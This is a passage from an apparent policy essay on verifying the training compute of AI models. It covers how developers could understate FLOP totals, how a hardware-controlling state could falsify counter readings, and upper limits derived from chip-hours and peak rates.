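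Billing records alone leave a developer considerable room to understate its total. Suppose a developer trains on rented H100s at 35% utilization, performs 1.2 × 10^25 model FLOPs and reports 9.0 × 10^24. The provider's records show about 9.6 million chip-hours. Over those hours, the false total implies a utilization of 26%, which looks normal. Counter readings held by the provider would show that the chips had performed more operations than the developer reported. The developer could still attribute the difference to recomputation, so the regulator would also need the compiled program to check that explanation.

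Existing tools could support much better checks than those done now. Cloud providers already have the billing data and could keep the tensor activity readings at little cost. A company that owns its data centers is harder to check, and a regulator would need an outside record of its chips and electricity use, or an insider willing to talk.

### A state that controls the hardware

Neither total is good evidence if the reporting party is a government that owns the chips, controls the buildings and may influence the chipmaker. It could supply false counter readings, or an accurate static estimate for one program while running another. The static method still has one advantage, because a verifier can do the arithmetic and re-run samples on computers that the government doesn't control. But this covers only the work that the government declared.

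Scher and Thiergart set a demanding standard for this case, that verification should make a violation many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. No method of counting FLOPs has come close to that in a published test. Ansari argues for a less absolute standard, similar to the one for nuclear inspections, that tampering should leave evidence inspectors are likely to find. That seems more realistic, though today's counters don't meet it either.

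Until sealed hardware exists, states would do better to rely on facts that inspectors can establish in person, such as how many chips are in a building, how they are connected and whether they have power. Chip-hours are a coarse measure, but multiplying them by the chip's peak rate gives an upper limit that a false utilization figure can't lower. In 90 days, 1,000 H100s can't perform more than 7.7 × 10^24 FLOPs in BF16, or 1.5 × 10^25 in FP8. The limit is only reliable if the peak rate is correct, and Baker and colleagues warn that a chipmaker could be working with the state. In that case, inspectors might have to open up some of the chips and measure what they can do.
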